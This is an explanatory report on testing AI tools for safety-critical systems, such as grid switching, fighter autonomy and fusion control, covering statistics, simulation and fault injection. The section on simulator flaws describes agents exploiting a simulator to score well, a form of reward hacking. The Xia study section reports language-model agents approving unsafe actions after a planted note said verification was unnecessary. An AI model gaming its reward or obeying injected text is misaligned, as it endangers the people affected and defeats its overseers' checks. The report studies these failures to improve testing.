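The raw failure rate of 3.2% (32/1,000) overstates the danger in normal use. The weighted rate is about 0.62% (0.96 × 0.4% + 0.04 × 6%). The team also has a far better estimate for the hard cases than 40 runs could give.

Reweighting depends on knowing the shares. The 4% figure comes from only 24 overloads, and a year of heavy maintenance could raise it. At 10%, the same test results would give an overall rate of 0.96%, barely within the limit. The company should therefore recalculate the rate whenever its pattern of outages changes, which takes minutes and requires no new trials. Reweighting can't correct for a situation that the team never sampled.

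### Carrying data from one stage to the next

The Department of Defense manual tells testers to use all relevant data as fully as possible, starting with the contractor's tests. The data are hard to combine because the tests differ in aim and realism, as *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) explains.

Bayesian methods can combine results from successive stages of testing. The team starts with a prior, which describes how plausible it considers each possible failure rate, and updates it as results arrive. The updated belief after one stage becomes the prior for the next. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), a report by the Acquisition Innovation Research Center for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes work on such methods to speed up weapons testing.

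Earlier results usually deserve less weight than later ones. Suppose the switching tool has completed 1,000 clean simulated runs, and the team decides that each counts as a fifth of a hardware-in-the-loop run. If the team began by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, it would need 298 clean hardware runs to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%. The simulated runs count as 200 of those, so the team needs only 98 clean runs on hardware.

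The saving is justified if the simulated runs provide as much evidence as the team assumed. But suppose the simulator used an outdated network map and the tool's true failure rate on the control-room computers is 2%, twice the limit. The tool would have about a 0.2% chance of completing 298 hardware runs without a failure, but about a 14% chance of completing 98. If the team had counted the simulated runs in full, it would have accepted the tool without any hardware runs.

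A strong prior can determine the conclusion almost by itself. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion already gives the system a 46% chance. The test raises the assessor's confidence by four percentage points, but a report that gave only the final figure would make the test look decisive.

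Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed a more cautious approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, such as 75% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. They then calculate the result for the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allowed for doubt about whether the trials are independent. Failure-free runs at first raised confidence in the software but eventually lowered it, because an unreliable system would also produce a very long failure-free record if the test cases were too easy or if its failures came in clusters.

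A nuclear protection system may be simple enough to contain no faults, in which case the confidence levels off instead of falling. By Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who is 70% sure that the software is faultless and sees a 10% chance of clustering can never be more than about 88% confident. A learned model can't plausibly be faultless, so its assessors need evidence of independence as well as more runs.

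Records of past failures need detail too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car. Under one set of cautious beliefs, an assessor who knew whether a failure was a missed danger or a false alarm permanently lost confidence after a single failure of either type. An assessor whose log didn't record the type of failure could regain confidence after enough runs without failure. Because the less detailed log supported a more optimistic claim, the company should log harmful, late and missing recommendations separately.

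### After 300 clean runs

Suppose the switching tool completes 300 simulated overloads, drawn at random from the expected mix, without a harmful recommendation. The tester can claim, with 95% confidence, that this version of the tool gives a harmful first recommendation in fewer than 1% of overloads from that mix (the exact limit is 0.99%). That doesn't rule out about three harmful recommendations in the next 300 overloads, which is four years of operation. Someone who started with no opinion about how often the tool fails should give it only even odds of getting through those four years without a harmful recommendation.

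The claim also assumes the runs were independent. If the 300 runs were 30 variations on each of ten storms, and the correlation was again 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 44 independent runs, and the limit would rise to 6.6%.

Only about 12 of the 300 runs would have had a second line out. Twelve clean runs rule out a failure rate of 22% or more, so the tool could still give harmful advice in one in five of the most dangerous overloads. The tester needs 299 clean runs with two lines out to make the 1% claim for those cases, and the simulator can finish them in two and a half minutes. Until then, the evidence supports using the tool when one line is out and following the written procedures when a second is out.

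## Simulation, hardware rigs and live trials

Only about three overloads a year happen on the company's grid while a second line is already out, so waiting for 299 real ones would take about a century. Simulating them takes minutes, but the results count as evidence only if the simulated grid behaves enough like the real one.

Air combat has the same shortage of real cases. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes data from real aircraft as scarce, costly and often classified. Shield AI, a US developer of AI pilots, says in *Autonomy for the World* that its agents fly millions of simulated dogfights a day. They have also flown a real fighter, in a programme that made 21 test flights in ten months.

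### What each kind of test can reveal

The table compares pure software simulation, hardware-in-the-loop testing and live trials for the switching tool. It uses assumed times of half a second for each simulated overload and 15 minutes for each run on the hardware rig, which has to operate in real time.

| | Software simulation | Hardware-in-the-loop | Live trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloads available | About 170,000 a day | About 96 a day | About 75 a year |
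| Main cost | Building and checking the simulator | The rig and the engineers who run it | Crews, safety arrangements and waiting for the right conditions |
| What is real | The AI's software | The software, its computers and perhaps some relays | Everything except what the team chooses to simulate |
| Faults it reveals best | Bad decisions, including in rare combinations of conditions | Late data, slow processors and faulty connections | Effects that nobody put in the simulator |

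Suppose every breaker in the simulator opens in a tenth of a second, but a real one at an old substation sticks and takes eight seconds. The rig would also miss this delay unless it included that breaker. A live trial could reveal it the first time an operator followed the tool's advice there.

Teams usually move from software simulation to hardware rigs to live trials because finding a system's bad decision in an overnight simulation costs much less than finding it in flight. They should still run some live trials early, because these show where the simulator is wrong.

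### Verification, validation and accreditation

US defence policy has a formal process for deciding when to trust a simulator. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines its three parts:

- Verification checks whether the simulator matches its developer's description and specifications.
- Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use.
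- Accreditation is the official certification that it is acceptable for that use.

A simulator can pass verification and fail validation if the developer specified the wrong thing and built it faithfully.

The Department of Defense manual *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), issued three months later, adds procedures for simulations that replace live data in operational and live fire tests. It allows such simulations when, for example, a live test would be too dangerous or too large, or the enemy's equipment is unavailable. The simulator's manager is responsible for verification and validation, but the operational test agency sets the criteria and decides on accreditation for operational tests.

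Suppose the army wants to simulate some of the recognition drone's flights because it can't arrange for rain during live trials. The agency first writes down the intended use, which is to predict the share of armoured vehicles the model finds at ranges of 1 to 4 km. It requires the simulated share to be within five percentage points of the live share in each kind of weather. Engineers then verify the software, for instance by checking that it draws rain as heavy as the specification requires.

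To validate the simulator, the team flies the drone and runs the simulator under matching conditions. It collects 600 live sightings in each kind of weather:

| Weather | Vehicles found in simulation | Vehicles found live | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 94% | 93% | 1 point |
| Haze | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Rain | 89% | 78% | 11 points |

If the sightings are independent, the live figures are uncertain by two to three and a half points. Allowing for that uncertainty, the simulator is within the limit in clear weather and haze but well outside it in rain. The average gap is only 4.7 points, so a single criterion for all weather would have hidden the failure in rain.

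The engineers discover that the simulator draws falling rain but no drops on the camera lens. They add the drops and adjust them until the simulated results match those from the rainy flights. Those flights can no longer validate the simulator, because the manual bars validating a simulator with data used to create, fit or train it. Until the team has data from new flights in rain, the agency can accredit the simulator only for clear weather and haze.

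The Department of Defense manual also requires the team to estimate two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from chance and shrinks as the team collects more data. Systematic uncertainty comes from a constant error, such as the missing drops, so running more simulated flights would not reduce it.

Someone may later want results at 6 km, a longer range than any live flight covered. The manual lets testers extrapolate using physical laws if they understand the simulator's limitations and quantify the uncertainty, but a lack of live data can prevent accreditation. Optics can predict how small a tank will look to the drone at 6 km, but the team would have to run the model on images of tanks that small to find out whether it still recognises them.

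For programmes on the central oversight list, a simulation must be accredited before the runs that count towards the evaluation, unless the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation grants a waiver. The simulated enemy needs separate approval, and the Department of Defense instruction gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately. This matters because a drone's success against an unrealistically weak simulated jammer is little evidence that it would succeed against a real one.

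### Multi-fidelity testing

In multi-fidelity testing, a team uses many cheap, rough runs to choose a few expensive, realistic ones, then uses the realistic results to correct the rough ones. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* explains that engineers need this approach because live tests supply too little data to describe a learned model's performance across its operating envelope, especially early in development.

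Suppose the grid company simulates 10,000 overloads and can run only 100 of them on its rig. It picks the 50 in which the tool came closest to overloading another line, because these are the most likely to expose a fault, and picks the other 50 at random. If it tested only the cases that looked dangerous in simulation, it would miss the dangerous ones that the simulator wrongly shows as safe.

The random cases also let the company correct the simulator's average. Suppose an overload takes 40 seconds to clear on average across all 10,000 simulated cases. The 50 random cases average 42 seconds in the simulator and 55 seconds on the rig, where data arrive late. The corrected average is:

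40 + (55 − 42) = 53 seconds

The company could have used the rig's average of 55 seconds directly, but the 50 cases happened to be slightly slower than usual, and the correction allows for that. If clearing times vary by similar amounts in both settings and have a correlation of 0.9, the corrected figure is about as precise as an average from 250 rig runs. If the correlation is below 0.5, the correction adds more random error than it removes, and the company should use the rig's results alone. It can't include the 50 hand-picked cases in the average because they were chosen to be unrepresentative.

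### The X-62A and the crewed F-16

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to develop AI pilots that people could trust, and chose dogfighting as the test problem.

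The agents were first tested in simulation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by one of the competing teams, describes simulated dogfights using a model of how an F-16 flies. Opponents included agents from DARPA, rival teams' agents and expert human pilots. In August 2020 the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot flying a simulator.

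DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft next, but the X-62A let the programme skip that phase and save a year or more, according to the agency's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The teams still had to work up to each live flight. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes software simulation, followed by hardware-in-the-loop simulation and further modelling, before takeoff.

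An older safety system made it reasonable to test an unproven AI agent in a full-size fighter. The Air Current, an aviation publication, reports that the system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot, who can also disconnect the AI at any time. Engineers left the system unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that every test point was therefore no riskier than a normal F-16 flight.

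The teams also set limits for the dogfights. Shield AI's criteria for breaking off include a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. Before live flight, it expected its agents to win more than 90% of matches they began on the offensive and to lose fewer than 10% of those they began on the defensive.

The first flights took place from December 1 to 16, 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory was testing its own agents for longer-range combat on the same aircraft, and it counts 12 flights by the two programmes. All the opponents were simulated. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' software in minutes, and the laboratory's team could revise an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours.

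DefenseScoop (2024) reports that ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler (2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Shield AI says its engineers revised agents between flights instead of waiting for formal test events.

Changing the software so often was safe mainly because the safety case didn't depend on the agents performing well. But because of those changes, the 21 flights did not all test the same version. They can show that the team's way of developing agents works, but they are much weaker evidence of how reliable the final agent was.

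DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues in flight but "some differences" from the simulated results, without giving figures. In one example from Shield AI, the company's agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot, so the pilots suggested a rule that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built the rule into the training, and the company says precision and safety improved in the next tests.

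In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then flew the aircraft at each other nose to nose. Kohler reports that they came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they were little more than a second apart.

The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. That is good evidence that the agents stayed within limits the pilots would accept, although it doesn't show whether the automatic system ever intervened. In the account published by the Air Force, Kohler doesn't say who won. The agents had an easier task than a pilot in combat, because human operators locked on to the targets for them.

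### What followed in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 students at the school worked with the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to train agents to dodge missiles. They chose the agents by multi-fidelity testing. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and tried them in simple simulations with randomly varied conditions. The best moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five were flown in about half a dozen flights that autumn. Varying the conditions at random, a method called domain randomisation, gives an agent a better chance of coping with the real aircraft because it has learned to cope with many slightly inaccurate versions of it.

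Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports billions of simulated missions and more than 100 in-flight test points. The company's engineers recreated the AI agents' real flight behaviour in the simulator, which let them correct and retest an agent within hours.

Most of the manoeuvres were what the pilots expected, but one agent that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose away, which left the crew floating out of their seats. A pilot would normally bank left and pull. A simulator can calculate such a manoeuvre correctly without anyone noticing how unpleasant or impractical it would be.

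The participants agreed that the agents' skills carried over to the real aircraft, but neither account gives a measured difference between performance in simulation and in flight. Because the missiles existed only in software, the flights tested the agents on a real aircraft but not against real missiles. An agent could have learned to dodge simulated missiles that turn less sharply than real ones, and the flights would not have revealed this.

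The next tests added a real infrared sensor, which the X-62A used in April 2026 to find and intercept a crewed T-38 jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that this time the AI itself locked on to the target. This is harder than using a simulated feed, which may always supply the target's exact position, because a real sensor can lose the target in cloud.

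Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but not the number of attempts. Even if every attempt succeeded, 27 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 10.5% for similar intercepts.

Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the school also tested new software meant to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, and integrated an outside developer's agent into the X-62A's systems. Engineers are now fitting a radar, and more elaborate tests should resume in early 2027. InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), a second-hand Ukrainian report, says the Air Force received more than 30 proposals for new tests, though it had planned to select three. Reliability claims require repeated tests on the same version of an agent,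 which a busier schedule would make harder.

### From a simulated plasma to a real one

Fusion research has a similar case, but with published error figures, unlike the Purdue reactor test. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, so that atomic nuclei can fuse. Without constant correction, the plasma can drift into the wall within milliseconds. Engineers normally manage the plasma's position, shape and current with several controllers, which they have to redesign or retune for new shapes.

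In 2022 the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported in *Nature* that a single neural network could control a fusion plasma. The network read magnetic sensors and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It learned by trial and error in a simulator that calculated how the plasma would respond to each voltage change.

To prepare for the move to real equipment, the team added sensor noise and the delays of the real power supplies to the simulator. Some properties of the plasma, such as its electrical resistance, were uncertain, so the team varied them during training within ranges based on past experiments. The team also penalised the network for entering conditions that the simulator represented poorly. This penalty limited what the network could learn but made the simulated results more believable.

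The network then had to run on the tokamak's control computer and produce an output every 100 microseconds. In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a set time. The team didn't retrain the network on the real machine.

In the first main demonstration, the typical error was under 1% of the target for the plasma's current and under a centimetre for the position of its edge, in a vessel about half a metre wide. Both errors were measured against the current and shape that the engineers requested, so they include the effects of imperfect control as well as errors in the simulator.

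One remaining error was a persistent offset in the current. Conventional controllers correct such offsets by keeping a running total of past errors. In follow-up work in 2023, the team gave its network similar information and made other changes to the training, which together reduced the offset. The improved shape control also worked on the real machine.

The tokamak team has stronger evidence of accuracy than the ACE team has published, but a failure in its trial would have been less serious. Losing the plasma in a small research machine usually only ends an experiment lasting a couple of seconds. In a power-producing tokamak, it could damage the wall, so engineers would need separate protection before a first trial of this kind.

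### Flaws in the simulator

A learning algorithm reinforces any behaviour that scores well, even if it works only because of a flaw in the simulator. Suppose a developer trains a version of the switching tool by trial and error, in a simulator that calculates each line's temperature once a minute from the current at that moment. The tool could learn to leave a line overloaded for 50 seconds and relieve it just before each calculation, which would keep the simulated temperature low even though a real line would overheat.

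More runs on that simulator would only make the tool look more dependable. The rig would repeat the mistake if it used the same simulated grid, even with real computers attached. A better check is to calculate the temperature every second, or to use a simulator that another team wrote independently. If the tool's score then drops sharply, the developer should suspect that the tool has exploited a flaw in the original simulator.

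Choosing the best of many agents makes the problem worse. Suppose 40 agents would each succeed 85% of the time in reality, and the simulator's error for each one is random, with a standard deviation of four points. The top agent will appear to succeed about 94% of the time. The team should expect this agent's score to fall in live trials, even if no agent has learned to exploit the simulator's flaws, and should judge it on new tests that were not used to select it.

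A simulator that is accurate in normal conditions can be badly wrong in an emergency. On August 10, 1996, a blackout cut power to about 7.5 million customers in western North America. When engineers later ran the same sequence of failures through the standard computer model of the grid, the simulated power swings died away, although the real ones had grown until the network broke apart. The engineers had to change several parts of the model, including how it represented customers' demand, before it reproduced the event.

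If the grid company validated its simulator only on routine line trips, it could make the same mistake with the switching tool. The simulator's results would be accurate for cases its operators already handle well, but misleading for the storm in which they most need help. Recordings of severe disturbances on other grids could fill part of the gap, if their owners kept enough detail and agreed to share them.

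## Testing under degraded conditions

Testers create degraded conditions by causing failures on purpose, a method called fault injection. For example, they may cut a data feed, corrupt a measurement or switch the model off. A recording of a past blackout can't replace these tests, because it covers only the failures that happened that day.

### Building the test

The test team first lists everything the switching tool relies on. Line loadings and breaker positions are obvious entries. Others are easy to forget because they have never failed, such as the clock that puts readings in order. For each dependency it wants to test, the team then chooses a fault and at least two levels of severity:

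| What the tool relies on | Fault | Mild version | Severe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line sensors | Readings stop | One substation | Half the network |
| Data link | Readings arrive late | 10 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Breaker positions | Readings are false | One wrong position | Several wrong positions that agree with each other |
| Control-room computers | An intruder gains access | Staff must isolate one computer | Staff must isolate all of them |
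| The model | It stops running | It restarts after a minute | It stays off throughout the storm |

If each of the five faults can be absent, mild or severe, there are 243 combinations (3<sup>5</sup>), and testing them all would take about 61 hours at 15 minutes per run on the hardware rig. The team could instead do one run without faults, ten with a single fault and 40 with two, which would take under 13 hours.

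Some pairs of faults are less useful to test together. When the model is off, false breaker positions can't mislead it, so that run tests only the fallback. Pairs that a single event could cause should take priority. A fire in a communications room might cut both the data link and the telephone line that operators would use to check breaker positions with staff on site.

How testers inject a fault can change the result. If they delete a reading, the tool receives an obvious gap. But a real sensor that fails may keep sending its last value, which looks like a healthy, steady reading. A tool that passes the test with deleted readings could still rank switching actions using loadings that are ten minutes old, so the team should inject both kinds of fault.

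Where testers introduce a fault also affects what they can learn. They can see how the tool reacts by altering the data just before it reaches the tool. Disconnecting a sensor at the substation also tests the alarms between the sensor and the tool. The operators shouldn't know when a fault is coming, but someone outside the exercise needs the authority to stop the exercise.

For each run, the team records when the fault began, when the tool or the operator detected it, when the fallback took over and when normal working resumed. It also counts warnings in the runs without faults, because a tool that warns constantly would detect every fault and still be useless. Recovery needs a separate check because a restored data link may deliver a backlog of old readings at once, and the tool has to discard them before it gives advice again.

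### Measuring the lost service

These times describe the control room's response. To measure the effect on customers, engineers can add up the service they lost. If Q(t) is the share of normal service that customers receive at time t, the resilience loss is the integral of the missing share, from the start of the disturbance to full recovery:

L = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt

The result is in full-service minutes. One full-service minute is equivalent to losing all service for one minute.

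Suppose the team freezes the same readings in two runs. In run A the tool warns the operator at once, and in run B it keeps giving advice based on the old readings. In both, service falls suddenly, stays at its lowest level for a while and then recovers in a straight line:

| | Lowest service | Time at that level | Recovery time | Resilience loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 70% | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.3 × 10 + ½ × 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes |
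| Run B | 60% | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.4 × 30 + ½ × 0.4 × 30 = 18 minutes |

If the region normally uses 1,000 megawatts, customers lose 100 megawatt-hours of supply in run A and 300 in run B. If the runs were otherwise identical, the missing warning tripled the loss.

A single number doesn't show how severe a disturbance was or how long it lasted. A six-minute total blackout and a ten-hour shortfall of 1% both lose six full-service minutes, the same as run A. The blackout would stop every lift and traffic light in the region, whereas the company might cover the shortfall by asking a few factories to use less power.

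The number also gives equal weight to all customers' power use, so a hospital counts no more than a warehouse that uses the same amount. The team could give the hospital more weight, but would have to agree on the weights before the test. Averages across runs can also mislead. If nine runs have no loss and one has a loss of 60 minutes, the average is six minutes, but the company should worry mainly about the run with the 60-minute loss.

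A run can go badly even when its resilience loss is zero. For example, an operator might keep every customer supplied by leaving a line at 130% of its rating, which risks a much larger failure later. The team should report the resilience loss together with the lowest level of service, the time taken to restore power to essential customers, the worst run and any equipment that exceeded its limits.

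### When an agent and its safety check share evidence

False data are harder to handle than missing data because they may not trigger a warning. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested what happens when an AI agent and its safety check rely on the same false evidence, as could happen with the switching tool and its power-flow check.

The study concerns local distribution grids with many solar installations. Solar power raises the voltage on nearby lines, so the grid operator sometimes limits how much each installation may export. In Xia's set-up, an AI agent receives a request to relax those limits and proposes an action. A separate program, the safety gate, uses a digital twin of the grid to predict the resulting voltage and rejects the action if the voltage would exceed 105% of its nominal value.

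The agent and an ordinary gate that checks the agent's proposed actions use the same estimate of the grid's condition and the same records of how the network is connected. Software calculates the estimate from a few utility sensors, reports from the solar installations and demand forecasts. If the estimate is wrong, the agent may propose a dangerous action and the gate may approve it for the same reason.

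Xia's alternative gate also uses data from customers' smart meters, which reaches the utility by another route. After the ordinary gate has approved an action, Xia's gate reads four meters where the twin predicts the largest voltage rises. It adds the predicted rise to each reading and checks the total against the limit. In the full version, it also carries out a quarter or half of the action as a probe and compares the actual rise with the prediction.

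For example, suppose a supply has a nominal voltage of 240 volts and a limit of 252. The true voltage is 250, but false data have lowered the estimate to 247. The action would add four volts. The ordinary gate predicts 251 volts and approves the action. The new gate starts from the meter reading of 250, predicts 254 and rejects it.

### How the gates performed

Xia simulated a standard test network with 123 connection points and added 26 solar installations. The simulation hid the true state of the grid from the agent and the gates. It generated 1,654 requests, roughly half unsafe, and placed them all close to the voltage limit to make the test demanding.

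The simulated attacker could falsify reports from the solar installations and knew the operator's model of the grid, but couldn't alter the utility's own sensors or the smart meters. In separate cases, Xia introduced six kinds of accidental error in the records and settings. In one kind, the records placed a solar installation on the wrong phase (one of the grid's three sets of wires).

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false solar data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase label | Safe requests rejected, no faults |
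|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate with tests for bad data | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| New gate, meters only | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| New gate, probe only | 94% | 21% | 3% |
| New gate, meters and probe | 3% | 12% | 22% |

With accurate data, the ordinary gate would have rejected 99% of the 147 unsafe requests in the false-data cases. Under attack, it approved about 140 of them, while the full version of the new gate approved fewer than five on average (3.1%). A stricter limit was a poor substitute for better evidence, since the 1% margin rejected every safe request and still approved 22% of the unsafe ones. Requesting a second reading from the solar installations also helped little, because the attacker could falsify that too.

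How the gate uses the meters also matters. Xia fed the same four readings into the software that estimates the grid's condition, and set this estimator and the direct meter check to reject about the same share of safe requests. The estimator approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check, because it averaged the accurate readings with the false ones. Giving all the solar data much less weight reduced the estimator's share to about 10%, but a utility would have to know in advance which source to distrust.

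The new gate reduces solar output by some amount, since it rejected 22% of safe requests. All of those were within 1% of the voltage limit, though, and Xia says the meter check almost never rejects a request further away. A utility could use the check only for requests close to the limit.

Wrong records were harder to handle than false data. If the phase label is wrong, the twin predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wires. The utility may also misinterpret the meter reading, because the meters' labels come from the same records. The probe helped because it tests how the grid actually responds, but the full gate still approved 12% of the unsafe requests.

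### Attackers who know about the gate

The 3.1% figure applies to an attack that Xia designed to fool the ordinary gate. Xia then let the attacker adapt to each gate and tested the adapted attacks on 300 new cases, 143 of them unsafe. At first, the adapted attack got 87% of the unsafe requests past the full version of the new gate. It worked by distorting the twin's prediction of the voltage rise, which still depended partly on what the solar installations reported.

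Xia closed this route by starting the twin from the export limits that the operator had set. The best adapted attack then got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 78% against the estimator that included the meter readings. A utility facing a well-informed attacker should plan around the 20% figure, although an attack that Xia did not try might get more through.

### AI agents with access to the meters

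Xia also used three of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, as the agent. Before deciding, the models could consult the estimate and the twin, read up to 12 meters and try part of an action. Xia expected the models without a gate to fail in the same way as the ordinary gate, because they had the same estimate and twin.

The agents read the meters in at least 89% of runs, noticed that the voltages were higher than the estimate, and reduced, rejected or escalated the requests. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under attack broke the voltage limit. However, these requests came from just 29 physical cases, each repeated with three models and two kinds of attack. If each case counts as one trial, the result rules out only failure rates above about 10%.

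The agents' checks were also voluntary. When Xia added a note to the data saying that verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two of the 29 unsafe requests, Sonnet approved one, and Opus approved none. Written instructions to check the meters prevented those approvals but didn't clearly help with wrong phase labels. In those cases, the three models together caused five violations without the instructions and seven with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

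Xia then applied the new gate to the decisions the agents had made without instructions. The gate removed seven violations and added none. The agents were also cautious, releasing only 68% to 76% of the requested solar power in safe cases without faults. A simple script that relied on the estimate released 96% with the gate in place.

In a final experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making the gate compulsory didn't reduce their violations, because nearly all of the remaining ones came from actions that the gate had wrongly approved. For a script that never called the gate, making it compulsory prevented all 72 violations but also blocked every safe release. A utility that doesn't know how careful its next agent will be has good reason to make the gate compulsory.

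The study covers one simulated network, one family of language models and snapshots of a steady grid. The simulated meter readings arrived without delay, but Xia notes that on-demand readings take minutes in practice. That delay might be acceptable for a decision about solar exports but would be too slow for the switching tool, whose operator has about ten minutes to clear an overload. The grid company would need a faster independent source, such as a current sensor on the line at risk with its own connection to the control room. Xia suggests trials with real inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, as one of the next steps.

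### Restarting a grid on Plum Island

Engineers were injecting faults into real grid equipment well before anyone proposed AI agents for control rooms. *Does practice make perfect?*, a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, says the main obstacle is that few grid operators would allow simulated cyberattacks on their live systems. DARPA avoided this problem by building a separate grid on Plum Island, New York.

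The grid was part of RADICS, a programme DARPA set up in 2016 to help utilities restart after a cyberattack. A power station generally needs some electricity to start. After a total blackout, engineers therefore carry out a "black start", in which they use a small generator that can start alone to start a larger one, then extend the supply step by step. This is difficult even when the instruments work. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes how an attack could make a substation appear to have power when it has none. Operators might then leave a whole area without electricity because they think it already has power.

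Researchers at the University of Illinois built small substations from equipment common in North America and linked them with power lines. From 2017 to October 2020, DARPA ran seven exercises in which volunteers from utilities tried to restore power while a team of skilled attackers worked against them.

*Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) is a first-hand account of part of the exercise that November. In the scenario, parts of the US grid had been down for a month and the backup batteries were empty. Two fictional utilities had to rebuild the supply on live 13,200-volt lines while the organisers added cyber and physical attacks. One utility also had to keep power flowing to a disused laboratory, which stood in for a site of national importance. The organisers put three tube figures, inflated by electric fans, on the laboratory to show whether it had power.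 Timing how long the figures stayed up would have given the resilience loss for that building.

The utility first restored the laboratory's supply by treating its computers as untrustworthy and sending workers to operate the switches by hand. Ukrainian utilities had used the same fallback after a cyberattack in December 2015. It worked in both cases, but it requires enough people who can reach the switches and know which ones to operate.

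The exercises also improved a machine-learning sensor built by Perspecta Labs, which picks up radio emissions from grid controllers and checks them for signs of abnormal software. At its first exercise, the sensor wasn't rugged enough for outdoor use and its warnings weren't reliable enough to act on. By the last exercise, it was sending alerts to the teams defending the grid. DARPA presents the final exercise as proof that the programme's tools can catch threats, but its account includes no detection rates or false-alarm counts. A utility could conclude that the tools worked in those exercises, but couldn't estimate how often they would work elsewhere.

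The last exercise also came closest to an operational test, because utility staff and the National Guard ran the tools. Until then, the researchers who built the tools had been in charge.

The US Department of Energy has since taken over the method. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, the department's annual exercise, Liberty Eclipse, uses the island's grid, which is energised but disconnected from the national one. NRECA's *Liberty Eclipse Offers Out Of The Box Cybersecurity Training*, written for rural electricity cooperatives, describes an exercise in which the organisers changed the attack scenarios twice a day and degraded communications. The Department of Energy's *CESER Supports the Oil and Natural Gas Subsector* (2026) reports that the 2025 exercise was the first to include oil and gas companies. Pipelines need electricity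 to pump fuel, and many power stations need gas, so a failure in either system can spread to the other.

*DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026) describes an exercise with more than 300 participants on site and three defending teams. The attackers played four roles: unskilled and noisy intruders, criminals stealing data, vandals, and a skilled group trying to stay hidden while causing physical effects. Varying the attacker is good practice because a team that catches a noisy intruder in minutes may miss a quiet one for days. The roles also need regular updating as AI models improve. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it.

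Liberty Eclipse is mainly a training exercise. The organisers encourage teams to share what they learn, in a setting where nobody is blamed for mistakes. They also collect data on how the teams perform, but a company that wanted to use the exercise as evidence for approving the switching tool would have to keep the tool at one version throughout and set its own pass criteria.

### What GridEx tests

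GridEx reaches many more organisations but doesn't involve the equipment. NERC, the grid reliability body, has run the exercise every two years since 2011. Staff stay at their own workplaces and receive timed messages describing events, according to a registration page from SANS, a security training company. They then respond as their emergency plans require.

GridEx VIII took place on November 18 and 19, 2025, followed by a discussion exercise for executives. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023. The scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state that included drones targeting the switchyard of a nuclear power station.

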